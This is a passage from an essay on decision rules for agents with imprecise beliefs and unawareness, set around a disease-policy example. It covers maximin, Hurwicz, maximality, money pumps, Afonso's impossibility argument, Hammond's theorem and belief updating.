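*Defusing cluelessness* discusses a simple alternative, which ranks each option by the midpoint between its highest and lowest expected values. This is Hurwicz's rule with α = 1/2. A competition judge pointed out that the rule violates independence, because adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse their ranking. The author accepted this and gave an example in which the set has four extreme members.

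| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Option 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Background | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Option 1 with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Option 2 with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The background adds the same amount to both options under each member, but the ranking reverses because different members now determine the ends of the ranges. The author notes that such a reversal can happen only where maximality gives no ranking, and thinks it may be acceptable if we care about the range of total outcomes. However, the background could consist of events the agent can't affect, and it is hard to see why these should determine which option is better. An impartial altruist would also have to know the value of everything else in the world before comparing two charities.

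#### Rejecting an option without endorsing the rest

Bradley suggests that a choice rule might only reject some options, rather than endorse the ones it permits. He compares such a rule to a vegetarian's reading of a menu, which rules out every dish with meat but doesn't make the remaining dishes equally good. If maximality only rejects options, then the policymaker can still have a further reason to choose F, even though maximality permits both F and D.

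Levi's own theory has this form. According to Schervish and colleagues, it applies E-admissibility first and then uses other considerations, such as security, to choose among the options that remain. If we apply E-admissibility to the convex hull and measure security by the worst expected value, the theory picks C from A, B and C. From A, B and D, it eliminates D at the first stage and leaves a tie between A and B.

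### The money pump

Two options are incomparable for an agent when it prefers neither and doesn't regard them as equally good. A sign of this is that the agent still prefers neither after one of them improves slightly. A and B are incomparable under maximality, and they remain so if A becomes better or worse by 0.01.

DiGiovanni lists a 2022 argument by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson among the objections to incomparability. It belongs to a family known as money pumps, in which an agent makes a series of trades, each permissible to it, and ends up worse off than it began. With the policymaker's options, it would go like this:

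1. She has A, and someone offers to exchange it for B. She prefers neither, so she may accept.
2. She now has B, and someone offers to exchange it for A minus a fee of 0.01. This is worth 0.99 if households are small and −0.01 if they are large. She doesn't prefer B to it, so she may accept again.
3. She now has A minus the fee, which is worse under both members than the A she started with.

E-admissibility permits the same trades, since the two rules agree whenever there are only two options. Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and equal weights avoid this particular money pump because they give every option a single number. Under any of these three rules, if B is at least as good as A, and A minus the fee is at least as good as B, then A minus the fee is at least as good as A. But A minus the fee is worse than A, so the agent must refuse at least one of the trades.

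The money pump relies on trades that the policymaker finds merely permissible, so it doesn't show that she must make them or that she could lose money by following her preferences. Schervish and colleagues prove that an agent using maximality, E-admissibility or maximin can't suffer a sure loss from any finite collection of bets, each of which it strictly prefers to not betting. Each such bet has a positive expected value under every distribution in the set, so their total does too, and therefore the total can't be negative in every state.

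DiGiovanni replies that the argument assumes *decision-tree separability*, the principle that what an agent may rationally choose at any point depends only on the choices and outcomes still ahead. When the policymaker has B and someone offers her A minus the fee, she faces the same remaining choices and outcomes as a person who had B all along. That person may accept, so by separability the policymaker may accept too. Without separability, she can refuse because she remembers giving up A for nothing and knows that accepting would complete a losing series of trades.

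He finds separability far less plausible than his own premise, that an impartial altruist needs an argument that one action has better expected consequences before preferring it. He also thinks such arguments don't address his question. Even if the pump showed that the policymaker should rank A and B, it wouldn't show which she should rank higher.

The second point is stronger than the first. Elga's objection about Sally relies on the same principle, and an agent that cares only about consequences has some reason to accept it.

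If the policymaker accepts only trades that she strictly prefers, she keeps A and never loses the fee, even without using her memory. But she also refuses both of Elga's bets, since neither is better than no bet under every distribution in the set, and so misses the certain gain of 5 dollars from taking them together. To avoid both losses, she needs to consider her choices together or have a complete ranking.

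### Planning for the worst member

Maximin gives a complete ranking without weights. Troffaes motivates it as a game against nature, in which nature sees the agent's choice and then picks the distribution that is worst for the agent. The agent's best strategy is to choose the option with the highest guaranteed expected value. Under maximin the policymaker chooses C, which guarantees her an expected value of 0.6, because neither A nor B guarantees her anything.

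Household size isn't an opponent and doesn't respond to her choice. The guarantee may still be worth having if failure would be catastrophic, or if she has to justify her decision to people who agree only on which distributions are possible. Troffaes considers maximin appropriate for someone interested only in the most pessimistic answer.

The drawback of maximin is that it considers only the worst case for each action. It picks D over F because 0.4 is higher than 0.39, even though F is better by 0.6 if households are large. Under maximality, the first member could only prevent a preference for F, but under maximin it makes the policymaker choose D. Minimax regret picks F, since F is worse than D by at most 0.01, while D can be worse than F by 0.6.

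Maximin also behaves oddly as beliefs become more definite, because it can pick an option it previously excluded. Troffaes points out that under maximality or E-admissibility, removing distributions from the set can only shrink the set of permitted options. From A, B and C, maximin picks only C, but if the policymaker learned that households were small, it would pick only A. That change is reasonable in itself, but it means that maximin's exclusion of A is no evidence that A is a bad option. As we saw, maximin also violates ordinary independence and can make an agent pay to avoid information.

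### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel use maximin in infra-Bayesianism, a theory they began publishing in 2020. They are concerned with hypotheses too complex for the agent to hold. An ordinary Bayesian agent needs precise hypotheses about its environment, one of which should be correct. If the environment contains the agent itself, or other agents at least as complex, no hypothesis the agent can hold will describe it exactly. This can happen even if the agent has thought of every relevant question.

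Infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to describe some features of the environment and leave the rest open. Suppose the agent sees an endless series of zeros and ones. One hypothesis might be that every second digit comes from tossing a fair coin, with no claim about the others. This hypothesis corresponds to the set of all environments that fit it. The agent evaluates each policy by its lowest expected value across these environments.

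The agent plans for the worst case because doing so gives a guarantee. If the true environment fits one of the agent's hypotheses, and the hypotheses are learnable, in the long run the agent will do at least as well as the best worst-case value available under that hypothesis. Planning for the best case gives no comparable guarantee.

The agent can also assign ordinary probabilities to its hypotheses. If hypothesis *Hᵢ* has probability *pᵢ*, the value of a policy *a* is

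*V*(*a*) = Σ *pᵢ* × min { EV(*a*, π) : π in *Hᵢ* }

This makes the theory less pessimistic than applying maximin to one large set. Suppose a gambler can play a machine worth 0.7 or one worth 0.4. She gives probability 0.95 to the hypothesis that the machines work normally, and 0.05 to the hypothesis that anything could happen, including a meteor that kills her before she collects her winnings. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case is 0 whichever machine she plays. The machines are therefore worth 0.665 and 0.38, and she plays the better one. If she instead put all these environments into one set without probabilities, both machines would have a worst case of 0, and she would have no reason under maximin to prefer either. If saying goodbye to her family had some small value when a meteor was coming, she might stop playing to do that instead.

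The policymaker can't use probabilities in this way to separate small households from large ones, because she would first have to think of household size. But an infra-Bayesian agent can at least state which digits its hypothesis leaves open.

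## Can a rule treat actions alike, look only at consequences and stand by its own choices?

Every rule discussed so far has some awkward consequence. In *A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness*, Pedro Afonso argues that no rule can meet all three of a set of standards that look harmless. The essay came out on 17 August 2026, the first day of the EA Forum's critique week. It was one of 76 entries in the essay competition, but Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, do not list it among the three winners or the seven other essays on the judges' shortlist.

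Afonso first objects to the use of utilities, the numbers that measure how good outcomes are, in DiGiovanni's series. Utilities get their meaning from how they combine with probabilities in expected values, and the theorems that justify maximising expected value either derive a single probability distribution or assume one. These theorems don't apply to an agent whose beliefs form a set of distributions, and Afonso sees no reason to keep utilities and invent a way to combine them with the set. Afonso thinks it would be more principled to replace the probabilities in such a theorem with sets and see what follows, but trying this led to a contradiction in very simple cases.

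### The three principles

The agent has a finite list of actions, and exactly one of a finite number of outcomes will occur. It chooses a probability for each action, and it can give one action probability 1 and the rest 0. The argument doesn't depend on the agent being able to rank its actions.

- *Consequentialism*: the agent's probabilities of choosing its actions depend only on its belief set.
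- *Symmetry* (Afonso gives this principle no name): if two actions exchange consequences under every member, the agent's probabilities of choosing them are exchanged too.
- *Reflective stability*: if the agent can either decide in its usual way or have the decision made in some other way, it chooses its usual way with probability 1. It makes this choice before learning the result of any chance event or the answer to any open question. The principle applies only if no other choice would have exactly the same consequences as its usual way.

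A set has no order, so consequentialism prevents the agent from treating one member as the first. It also prevents the agent from using the names of its actions or the facts behind the members. Afonso accepts that the correct method might allow other factors to matter, but thinks it shouldn't require them to.

A commenter on the post was puzzled by the exchange of consequences. Suppose A is letting the infant Hitler live, B is killing him, and the event is the Holocaust. If A guarantees the event and B prevents it, how could their consequences be exchanged? Afonso replied that the exchange describes a second scenario, which need not be related to the first except that each action now has the consequences the other had before. For example, someone might have switched the cables of two buttons. The commenter had thought both descriptions were of the same scenario, and accepted the answer.

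The example shows that symmetry is a strong assumption. Someone who thinks killing a child is wrong whatever the consequences will not treat the two buttons alike. To fit that person into the argument, we would have to count the killing itself as part of the outcome.

### The proof

The proof uses options A and B from the previous section. The belief set has two members, (A 1, B 0) for small households and (A 0, B 1) for large ones, where the numbers are each option's chance of containing the disease.

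*The policymaker must give A and B an even chance.* Let *p* be her probability of choosing A, and suppose the consequences of A and B are swapped. The member (A 1, B 0) becomes (A 0, B 1) and vice versa, so the belief set is unchanged. By symmetry, her probability of choosing A is now 1 − *p*. By consequentialism, it is still *p*. So *p* = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 1/2.

*She must refuse to hand the decision to a deputy who picks A 75% of the time.* The table shows the chance of containing the disease.

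| Who decides | Small households | Large households |
|---|---|---|
| 75% deputy | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Policymaker | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Choosing the deputy with any probability above zero would move her away from (0.5, 0.5), so no other choice has the same consequences as deciding for herself. Reflective stability therefore requires her to choose herself with probability 1.

*With a coin toss added, she must do the opposite.* This time, she can either decide for herself or appoint a deputy who always picks B. After she chooses, someone will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, whoever she chose decides between A and B. If it lands tails, the disease will be contained if and only if households are small, whatever anyone does.

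| Who decides | Small households | Large households |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1 = 0.75 | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.25 |
| Always-B deputy | ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 |

To be reflectively stable, she must again choose herself, which now means choosing (0.75, 0.25) over (0.5, 0.5). But these are the same two options as in the earlier table, with the names of the deciders exchanged, and under consequentialism she can't base her choice on the names. She therefore has to choose (0.5, 0.5), as she did before. This contradicts reflective stability, so no agent can satisfy all three principles.

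Symmetry is needed only to make the policymaker mix A and B. If she keeps track of which member has small households, nothing forces her to an even chance. But if she still insists on some mixture, say A with probability 0.6, a similar pair of offers produces the same contradiction, because the numbers on the tails side can always be chosen so that her own way and a deputy's change places. She avoids the contradiction if she simply picks A because she thinks small households are more likely than not.

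An agent with a single distribution avoids the problem. If the policymaker gives small households probability 0.9, she averages the two members into one, (A 0.9, B 0.1), and always picks A. When the only question is whether some event happens, maximising its probability satisfies all three principles. Ties don't violate reflective stability, because two options with the same probability of success have identical consequences, and the principle doesn't restrict the choice between such options.

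### What the familiar rules do

The next table applies the choice rules from the previous section to both offers. It assumes that the policymaker gives A and B an even chance when she decides for herself, and that she can also choose at random between herself and the deputy.

| Rule | Herself or the 75% deputy | Herself or the always-B deputy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected value | Herself | The deputy |
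| Hurwicz, α = 0.3 | Herself | The deputy |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.7 | The deputy | Herself |
| Minimax regret | An even chance of each | An even chance of each |
| Equal weights | Either | Either |
| Maximality | Either | Either |

As the proof requires, no row has "Herself" twice. An optimistic agent, with α = 0.7, rejects its own way of deciding at the first opportunity. It values A and B at 0.7 each, but symmetry requires it to toss a coin between them, and it values the toss at only 0.5.

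Minimax regret also fails without the coin. The policymaker's own way falls short of the 75% deputy by 0.25 if households are small, and the deputy falls short of her own way by 0.25 if they are large. Choosing each with probability 1/2 halves the largest shortfall, so the rule doesn't choose her own way with certainty.

We could instead measure regret against every plan that anyone might follow. Before the coin is introduced, the best plan is certain to succeed under either member. The policymaker's largest regret is 0.5 if she decides herself and 0.75 if she leaves the choice to the 75% deputy, so she decides herself. With the coin, the best plan is worth 1 if households are small and 0.5 if they are large. Her largest regret is then 0.25 if she decides herself and 0.5 if she leaves the choice to the always-B deputy, so she still decides herself. This version of regret gives the answer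 that reflective stability requires in both cases, but it gives up consequentialism because it treats the same two options differently depending on which plans were once possible.

### Is it enough that the agent may choose itself?

Equal weights and maximality violate reflective stability only because reflective stability requires certainty. Under equal weights, (0.75, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5) both average 0.5, so the policymaker has no reason to insist on either, and it seems harsh to call her unstable for this. If a rule can permit several options, and stability requires only that the agent's usual way of choosing be among them, the contradiction disappears, because she may choose herself both times.

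This weaker principle is easy to satisfy in general, since a rule that accepts every option satisfies it, but the more useful rules can fail it in other cases.

Suppose the policymaker follows maximality, and a coin toss will decide whether she chooses between A and C or between B and C. Option C, as before, succeeds with probability 0.6 whatever the household size. Maximality permits her to choose A in the first case and B in the second. If she usually does so, her overall chance of success is 0.5 under both distributions in the set, while a deputy who always picks C would succeed with probability 0.6. Her usual way of choosing is therefore unacceptable by her own rule. Elga's two bets exploit the same weakness.

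Equal weights fail for a different reason. Suppose the set has three members: small households, large ones with three generations, and large ones that combine several siblings' families. A is certain to work if households are small and fails otherwise. B fails if they are small and has a 0.9 chance of working if they are large, whichever kind they are. As before, this choice arises only if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the disease will be contained only if households combine siblings' families.

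After heads, the two kinds of large household give the same chances (A 0, B 0.9), so they count as one member of the set. The set then has two members, and the rule gives each a weight of 1/2. A averages 0.5 and B averages 0.45, so the policymaker picks A. Before the coin toss, the three members are distinct, and each has a weight of 1/3.

| Choice after heads | Small | Three generations | Siblings' families | Average |
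|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| B | 0 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.47 |

She would now rather leave the decision to the always-B deputy, so even the weaker principle fails. If she kept a weight of 1/3 on each kind of household after heads, she would pick B herself, but her choice would then depend on something that isn't in the belief set over outcomes. Near-copies already changed the choice that equal weights lead to, and here the number of copies depends on the coin.

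The demand for certainty causes the contradiction in Afonso's proof. Dropping that demand makes the principles compatible, but it doesn't make either maximality or equal weights reliably stable.

### Changing one's mind after the coin

Maximin has a more serious problem. An agent is dynamically consistent if she still wants to carry out her best plan when the time comes, but an agent who uses maximin can strictly prefer to do something else. Suppose the policymaker plans, before the coin toss, to pick A with probability *x* after heads. Her chance of success is then (1 + *x*)/2 if households are small and (1 − *x*)/2 if they are large. The lower of these is (1 − *x*)/2, which is highest when *x* is 0, so her best plan is always to pick B after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, her chances are *x* and 1 − *x* respectively. The lower of these is highest when *x* is 1/2, so she now prefers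 to pick A or B with equal probability.

Before the toss, planning B for heads makes sense because the tails side already covers her if households are small, and B covers her if they are large. Once the coin has landed heads, she no longer has the cover from the tails side, and B is just a bet on large households.

Changing her mind can leave her worse off. If success is worth 1, she would pay 0.1 before the toss to bind herself to B, since this raises her lowest expected value from 0.25 to 0.4. After heads, she would pay another 0.1 to be released, which raises it from −0.1 to 0.3. Her expected value is then 0.3 under both members, but it would have been 0.5 if she had made neither payment. If the coin lands tails, she gains nothing from the 0.1 she paid. She can avoid these losses by foreseeing that she would buy her release, but then she must also give up her best plan.

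#### Keeping to the plan

A policymaker can also choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it, as with Elga's two bets. *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees* (2012) calls this kind of solution "resolute". A resolute policymaker using maximin picks B after heads and never wants a deputy.

She does have to give up consequentialism. After heads, she has the same belief set as someone who was offered A and B with no coin, yet that person would mix them evenly. If tails had instead guaranteed success with large households and failure with small ones, she would have planned to pick A. So her choice after heads depends on what would have happened after tails.

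This is awkward for an agent that cares only about the consequences of its actions, since nothing on the tails side can happen any more. It is less awkward for a government that announced a policy in advance and has reasons to keep its word, but then keeping its word is a consequence it cares about, and the belief set should include it.

Economists know this conflict from work on ambiguity aversion, the preference for known chances over unknown ones. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues explain in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity* that an ambiguity-averse agent generally has to give up either dynamic consistency or consequentialism, by which they mean ignoring the parts of a decision tree that can no longer be reached. They had people choose between bets on an urn before and after receiving a signal. Most ambiguity-neutral participants satisfied both principles,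 and most ambiguity-averse ones satisfied consequentialism. So people who dislike unknown chances don't usually seem to reason like the resolute policymaker, though this doesn't settle whether they should.

### Raiffa's coin

In 1961, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa used an even chance like the one between A and B to argue against ambiguity aversion. Suppose one urn contains 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and another contains 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown proportion. You bet on any colour except red, and win if a ball drawn from the urn containing that colour matches it. Many people prefer white, with its known chance of 49%, to either green or yellow. Raiffa advised them to toss a coin and bet on green if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. This wins with probability 50% whatever the second urn contains, so betting on white is a mistake. *Randomize at your own Risk*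 summarises the argument as saying that randomising can turn uncertainty into ordinary risk.

As with the mixture of A and B in the previous section, a maximin agent no longer wants to act on the result once the coin has landed, so Raiffa's coin helps only someone who will follow through. Bade (2016), in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, points out that agents who follow through with every plan that was best at the start behave just like Bayesians. She proposes a compromise in which agents keep to their best plans unless these involve randomising. Their attitudes to ambiguity can then affect what they do.

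The result also depends on the order of averaging. Afonso has the agent average over the coin under each member, then compare the members. The policymaker could instead find the worst case on each side of the coin and average those. Under the always-B deputy, the worst case is 0 on both sides. If she decides for herself, it is 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails, for an average of 0.25. She would then choose to decide for herself, and there would be no change of mind.

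Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey study this choice in *Randomization and dynamic consistency* (2015) and show that a dynamically consistent agent is indifferent to randomising before the uncertainty resolves, but may strictly prefer some randomising afterwards. According to Li, Rohde and Wakker (2024), in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*, several long-running debates, including one about hedging in ambiguity experiments, are about which of two layers to combine first.

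Even if the policymaker works out each side of the coin first, she can't satisfy all three principles. She would choose (0.75, 0.25) over (0.5, 0.5) when the coin is involved and the reverse when it isn't, which violates consequentialism as Afonso defines it. She would also treat the coin that decides whether she gets to choose differently from the coin she tosses to choose between A and B. If she treated them alike, her even mixture would have a worst case of 0, as A and B do, and she would have no reason to insist on it.

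Jesse Clifton, one of the competition's judges, raised a related doubt about the winning essay, which argues that some actions are worse than a random choice between others under every distribution. Aldred and Tremlett report that he questioned whether consequentialists with imprecise probabilities have to prefer randomising. If they don't, the policymaker may have no objection to the 75% deputy, and reflective stability is too strict a requirement for her.

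### Milnor's axioms

The ways in which the rules fail resemble a result from the 1950s. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a research memorandum whose published version appeared in 1954, studied rules for an agent that knows which states are possible but has no probabilities for them. We can write such a problem as a table with a row for each action and a column for each state. Four of Milnor's axioms bear on the present argument:

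- The names and order of the rows and columns make no difference.
- Adding the same amount to every entry in a column doesn't change how the actions rank.
- Repeating a column doesn't change how they rank.
- Adding a new row doesn't change how the old rows rank.

Each of the four axioms looks reasonable, but no complete ranking can satisfy them all and also place an action above any other that it beats in every column. Maximin violates the axiom about adding to a column, equal weighting violates the one about repeating a column, and minimax regret violates the one about adding a row.

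The deputies exposed the same weaknesses. The tails side of the coin adds 1/2 to every plan's chance of success if households are small and nothing if they are large, which changes what maximin recommends. The two kinds of large household become a repeated column after heads. Replacing a choice between A and B with a choice between deciders changes the rows, which can change what minimax regret recommends.

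*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) adds that Hurwicz's own account of his rule came before Milnor's paper and credits its axioms to Herman Chernoff. So the idea of testing rules for choice under ignorance against lists of axioms is as old as most of the rules. Afonso contributes a proof that doesn't need a ranking of actions. It uses only the probabilities with which an agent chooses its actions, so it also covers agents that regard some actions as incomparable.

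### Hammond's theorem

A second precursor works with decision trees instead of tables. In Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, the branch points of a tree are choices, chance events with known probabilities, or uncertain facts with no probabilities attached. A rule says which options are acceptable at each choice, and it always accepts at least one. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, published a summary of the theorems eight days before Afonso's post. The AI model Claude Opus 5 wrote it, and Hammond approved it. It lists five premises:

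1. *Consequentialism*: if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both.
2. *Consistency*: at any choice, the rule recommends what it would recommend if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
3. *Unrestricted domain*: the rule applies to every finite tree.
4. *Continuity*: a small change in the probabilities can't make an acceptable option suddenly unacceptable.
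5. *State-independence*: an uncertain fact that doesn't affect what the agent receives doesn't affect its choice.

From the first three, Hammond derives a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies ordinary independence. Adding the fourth gives expected utility. With the fifth and two technical assumptions, the agent behaves as if it had probabilities for the uncertain facts as well.

Consistency and consequentialism together rule out both the maximin agent that changes its mind and the resolute one that doesn't. If we treat household size as the uncertain fact, the policymaker has to behave as if small households had some probability *w*. Under Afonso's principles, she can't tell the two members apart, so *w* must be 1/2 in the choice between A and B, which makes every option in the proof tie. Hammond's rule can accept all the tied options, but Afonso's has to pick one with certainty,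 which leads to the contradiction.

DiGiovanni replied to Grilo that the theorem shows only that we can *represent* an agent's behaviour by a complete ranking. His own question is whether people should have complete preferences while they are still comparing their options. Grilo agreed. If a rule accepts two options, they are equally good in the theorem's ranking, but an agent that found them incomparable and picked arbitrarily would behave in the same way.

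That is true of a single pair of options, but not of several. In the money pump, the policymaker finds A and B both acceptable, and also B and "A minus a fee", yet she would never accept A minus the fee when she could have A. If "both acceptable" meant "equally good", A and A minus the fee would also be equally good. No complete and transitive ranking fits her behaviour, so she must violate at least one of Hammond's premises. DiGiovanni's better answer is to reject decision-tree separability, as he does in response to the money pump.

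Someone could also object that Hammond's agent can see the whole tree, while an unaware agent can't draw the branch for household size. Hammond has since worked on trees that grow in ways nobody can model in advance, and Hammond (2026) regards this inability as a more severe limitation than unawareness. Economists usually model unawareness with a universal set of states. The belief set in Afonso's proof comes from such a model, so the objection applies to that proof as much as to the 1988 theorem.

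### The ways out that Afonso suggests

Afonso offers several ways to respond and doesn't conclude that rational choice is impossible. One is to define reflective stability with "equivalence classes", though Afonso doesn't explain how. Perhaps the agent would count as choosing itself whenever it picked an option it ranked equal to its own. This would help an agent with equal weights in the original proof, where everything ties, but not a maximin agent, which strictly prefers the always-B deputy.

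Another suggestion is that whatever replaces utility for belief sets should come from the structure of minds rather than from theorems about coherent choice. Afonso points out that those theorems never determined which utility function an agent should have, so it may be a mistake to expect them to supply its replacement. This would explain why such agents need not follow the three principles, but it leaves the policymaker without advice.

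Afonso raises, without endorsing it, the bleakest possibility, that some states of belief have no proper response and whatever an agent does in them is wrong. The policymaker still has to pick A, B or a mixture, and the three principles differ in how much she would lose by breaking them. When the options tie, she loses nothing by giving up certainty about her own way of deciding, whereas a maximin agent that changes its mind can pay two fees for a worse result.

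The remaining way out, mentioned earlier, is that it may make no sense to be unaware of a bit. The proof gives this some support, because it requires an agent that considers both members but can't use any difference between the facts behind them. Someone who has thought of household size can use such differences and may find evidence that favours one answer, while anyone who hasn't thought of it never faces the choice between deputies in the form the proof requires.

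## What changes when the agent learns a fact or becomes aware of the proposition?

The policymaker can learn whether people will comply, a question she has already considered, or she can think of household size for the first time. Grant and colleagues update her beliefs by a different rule in each case. Learning a fact changes the probabilities in each member of the belief set but doesn't divide her states further. Becoming aware of a proposition divides the states more finely and reduces the number of members in the set. In their model, the two kinds of change alternate, and an agent can learn only facts that it can already express.

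### Learning whether people will comply

Suppose that before the policymaker has to choose, a survey tells her whether compliance will be high. She conditions each member of the set on the answer separately, a method called full Bayesian updating. The table shows the campaign's chance of success before and after the survey.

| | Small households | Large households | Fully aware |
|---|---|---|---|
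| Before the survey | 7/11 | 9/26 | 23/48 |
| People will comply | 1 | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| People won't comply | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |

The quarantine is worth 2/5 in every case. Before the survey, the campaign and the quarantine are incomparable. If the survey shows that people will comply, the campaign is better under both distributions in the set, so maximality rules out the quarantine. If it shows that they won't, the campaign is better by 0.1 with small households and worse by 0.4 with large ones, so the options are still incomparable. A fully aware policymaker would then choose the quarantine, because the campaign's expected value is 1/3, which is less than 2/5. An unaware policymaker would also choose the quarantine under maximin, minimax regret or equal weights.

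The survey is useful to her even though it may not settle the choice. She can plan to run the campaign if people will comply and impose the quarantine otherwise. This plan is worth 0.56 if households are small and 0.47 if they are large. Both values are higher than the 2/5 she gets from always imposing the quarantine.

Grant and colleagues justify this way of updating with two axioms from earlier work by Ghirardato and co-authors. The first requires an agent that has learned a fact to be indifferent between actions that differ only where the fact is false. The second requires that, if two plans agree wherever the fact is false, the agent unambiguously prefers one of them before learning the fact exactly when it unambiguously prefers that plan afterwards. For example, the plan above and "always quarantine" differ only if people comply. The policymaker prefers the plan under both members before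 the survey, and the campaign under both members once she learns that people will comply. Preferences that depend on a rule such as maximin can still reverse, because the second axiom doesn't cover them.

### Dilation

The range of probabilities for the campaign's success is about 0.29 wide before the survey and 0.5 wide after it, whichever answer she gets. It seems odd that she can predict her beliefs will become less definite.

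The extreme form of this effect is called dilation. A question dilates an agent's beliefs about an event if every possible answer leaves a wider range for that event that contains the old one. Here, each answer widens the range but also moves it up or down, from between 0.35 and 0.64 to either between 0.5 and 1 or between 0 and 0.5. Neither new range contains the old one, so this isn't dilation.

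We can get true dilation by changing the numbers. Suppose compliance has probability 1/2 whatever the household size. With small households, the campaign works exactly when people comply, and with large households it works exactly when they don't. The campaign's chance of success is then 1/2 under both members. After the survey, whatever the answer, that chance is 1 under one member and 0 under the other.

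Before this survey, the policymaker prefers the campaign to the quarantine under both distributions in the set. Afterwards the two options are incomparable, and if she uses maximin she will choose the quarantine. She can foresee that her chance will be 2/5 with the survey and 1/2 without it. To avoid seeing the answer, she would therefore accept a chance up to 0.1 lower than 1/2. An agent with a single distribution would never accept a lower chance to avoid information of this kind, because it could ignore the answer and do as well as before.

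### What the set fails to learn

The survey is also evidence about household size, since the probability of compliance is 3/11 if households are small and 9/13 if they are large. A fully aware policymaker who learns that people will comply therefore lowers her probability of small households from 11/24 to 1/4. If she learns that they won't, she raises it to 2/3. These new probabilities give the values 5/8 and 1/3 in the table.

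An unweighted set can't represent this change. Full Bayesian updating removes a member only if it gave the observed fact probability zero, so every other member stays in the set, however badly it predicted the fact.

More evidence makes the problem worse. Suppose the policymaker surveys ten towns, compliance is independent between towns given household size, and all ten comply. That result is about 11,000 times more likely with large households than with small ones. The fully aware policymaker now gives small households a probability of about one in 13,000. The unaware policymaker still has both members of the set, and under one of them the next town has only a 3/11 chance of complying.

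Evidence weakens the earlier defence of maximality, that nothing makes one member of the set more credible than another. The policymaker has no starting weights, but her two members assign the evidence different probabilities, so she can see which one predicted it better. Even someone who began 99% confident of small households would end up below 1% after seeing ten towns comply. The conclusion hardly depends on the starting weight, so it isn't arbitrary in the way that a guess at *w* is.

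She could instead keep only the member that gave the evidence the highest probability, a method called maximum-likelihood updating. A single survey is too little evidence for this. She would keep the member for large households if people comply and the one for small households if they don't. The campaign then has a 1/2 chance of success either way, so she always runs it, although a fully aware policymaker would impose the quarantine when people won't comply. She could compromise by removing only members that gave the evidence a much lower probability than the best one did, but she would have to decide how much lower.

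### Becoming aware of household size

Now suppose that, instead of seeing a survey, the policymaker thinks of household size. Each of her four states divides into one with small households and one with large households. She assigns a probability to small households, and the two distributions in her set merge into a single distribution over eight states. If that probability is 11/24, her probability that the campaign succeeds is 23/48, the same as the fully aware policymaker's.

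Grant and colleagues prove that this happens generally. When an agent becomes aware of a proposition, each pair of distributions in the set that differ only in the proposition's truth value merges into a weighted average. This doubles the number of states and halves the number of distributions that generate the set.

If the agent still hasn't considered other propositions, some of the range remains. The table shows this for the earlier extension of the example, in which the policymaker had also never considered whether the disease spreads mainly by touch.

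| Newly considered | Campaign's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Neither proposition | 0 to 1 |
| Household size only | 1/8 to 5/6 |
| Spread by touch only | 9/26 to 7/11 |
| Both | 23/48 |

She reaches 23/48 whichever proposition she thinks of first. Thinking of touch narrows the range more, so how much each discovery narrows it depends on how strongly the proposition affects the result.

#### The source of the new weight

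The belief set does not contain 11/24, so the policymaker has to get it from somewhere else. In the example, Grant and colleagues suppose that she assigns the correct probability. They add that she could estimate it from the trials once someone had measured household size in them, provided the trial data were representative. Her new distribution matches the fully aware one only if the proportion of small households in the trials equals the probability of small households in her country.

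She may not need the measurements. Statisticians can use expectation-maximisation to fit a model with an unobserved variable. They estimate how likely each observation is to belong to each group, choose the model that best fits those estimates, and repeat. Grant and colleagues liken this to the alternation between awareness and learning that they describe, and conjecture that a boundedly rational person might follow a real-time version of the statistical procedure.

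The weight must also reflect what she has already learned. Suppose she learned that people will comply before she thought of household size. She should then merge the two members with a weight of 1/4 on small households, which gives 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8. A weight of 11/24 would wrongly give 35/48, or about 0.73. She would also get 5/8 if she had thought of household size first and then learned about compliance. So the order makes no difference as long as she reconsiders the old evidence, including what it implies about the new proposition.

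However, an agent can think of a proposition without having a probability for it, although the model assumes that a fully aware agent always has one. Someone who bets on an urn with blue and yellow balls in an unknown proportion has considered both colours and may still have no definite probability for either. Similarly, if the policymaker has no grounds for a weight, she can be fully aware of household size and still keep both members of the set. But she can now look up the average household size in a census.

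### Keeping the old ratios

Economists and philosophers have also proposed rules for agents that have a single distribution before and after their awareness grows. The best known is reverse Bayesianism, which Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive from axioms about preference. The rule is that becoming aware of something new shouldn't change how likely the old possibilities are relative to each other. If *P* is the old distribution and *P*⁺ the new one, then for any two old states *s* and *t* with positive probability,

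*P*(*s*) / *P*(*t*) = *P*⁺(*s*) / *P*⁺(*t*).

Karni and Vierø build their states from actions and consequences. A state says which consequence each action would have, so two actions with two possible consequences give four states. This lets them distinguish three kinds of discovery:

- *A new consequence.* With three consequences instead of two, there are nine states. Europeans who caught syphilis after the voyages to the New World discovered a new consequence of sex.
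- *A new action.* With three actions and two consequences, there are eight states, and each old state has divided into two. The invention of sound recording was a discovery of this kind.
- *A new link between an action and a consequence.* The list of states stays the same, but the agent now considers possible some states that it had ruled out. French doctors in Panama stood hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without realising that mosquitoes bred there and spread yellow fever.

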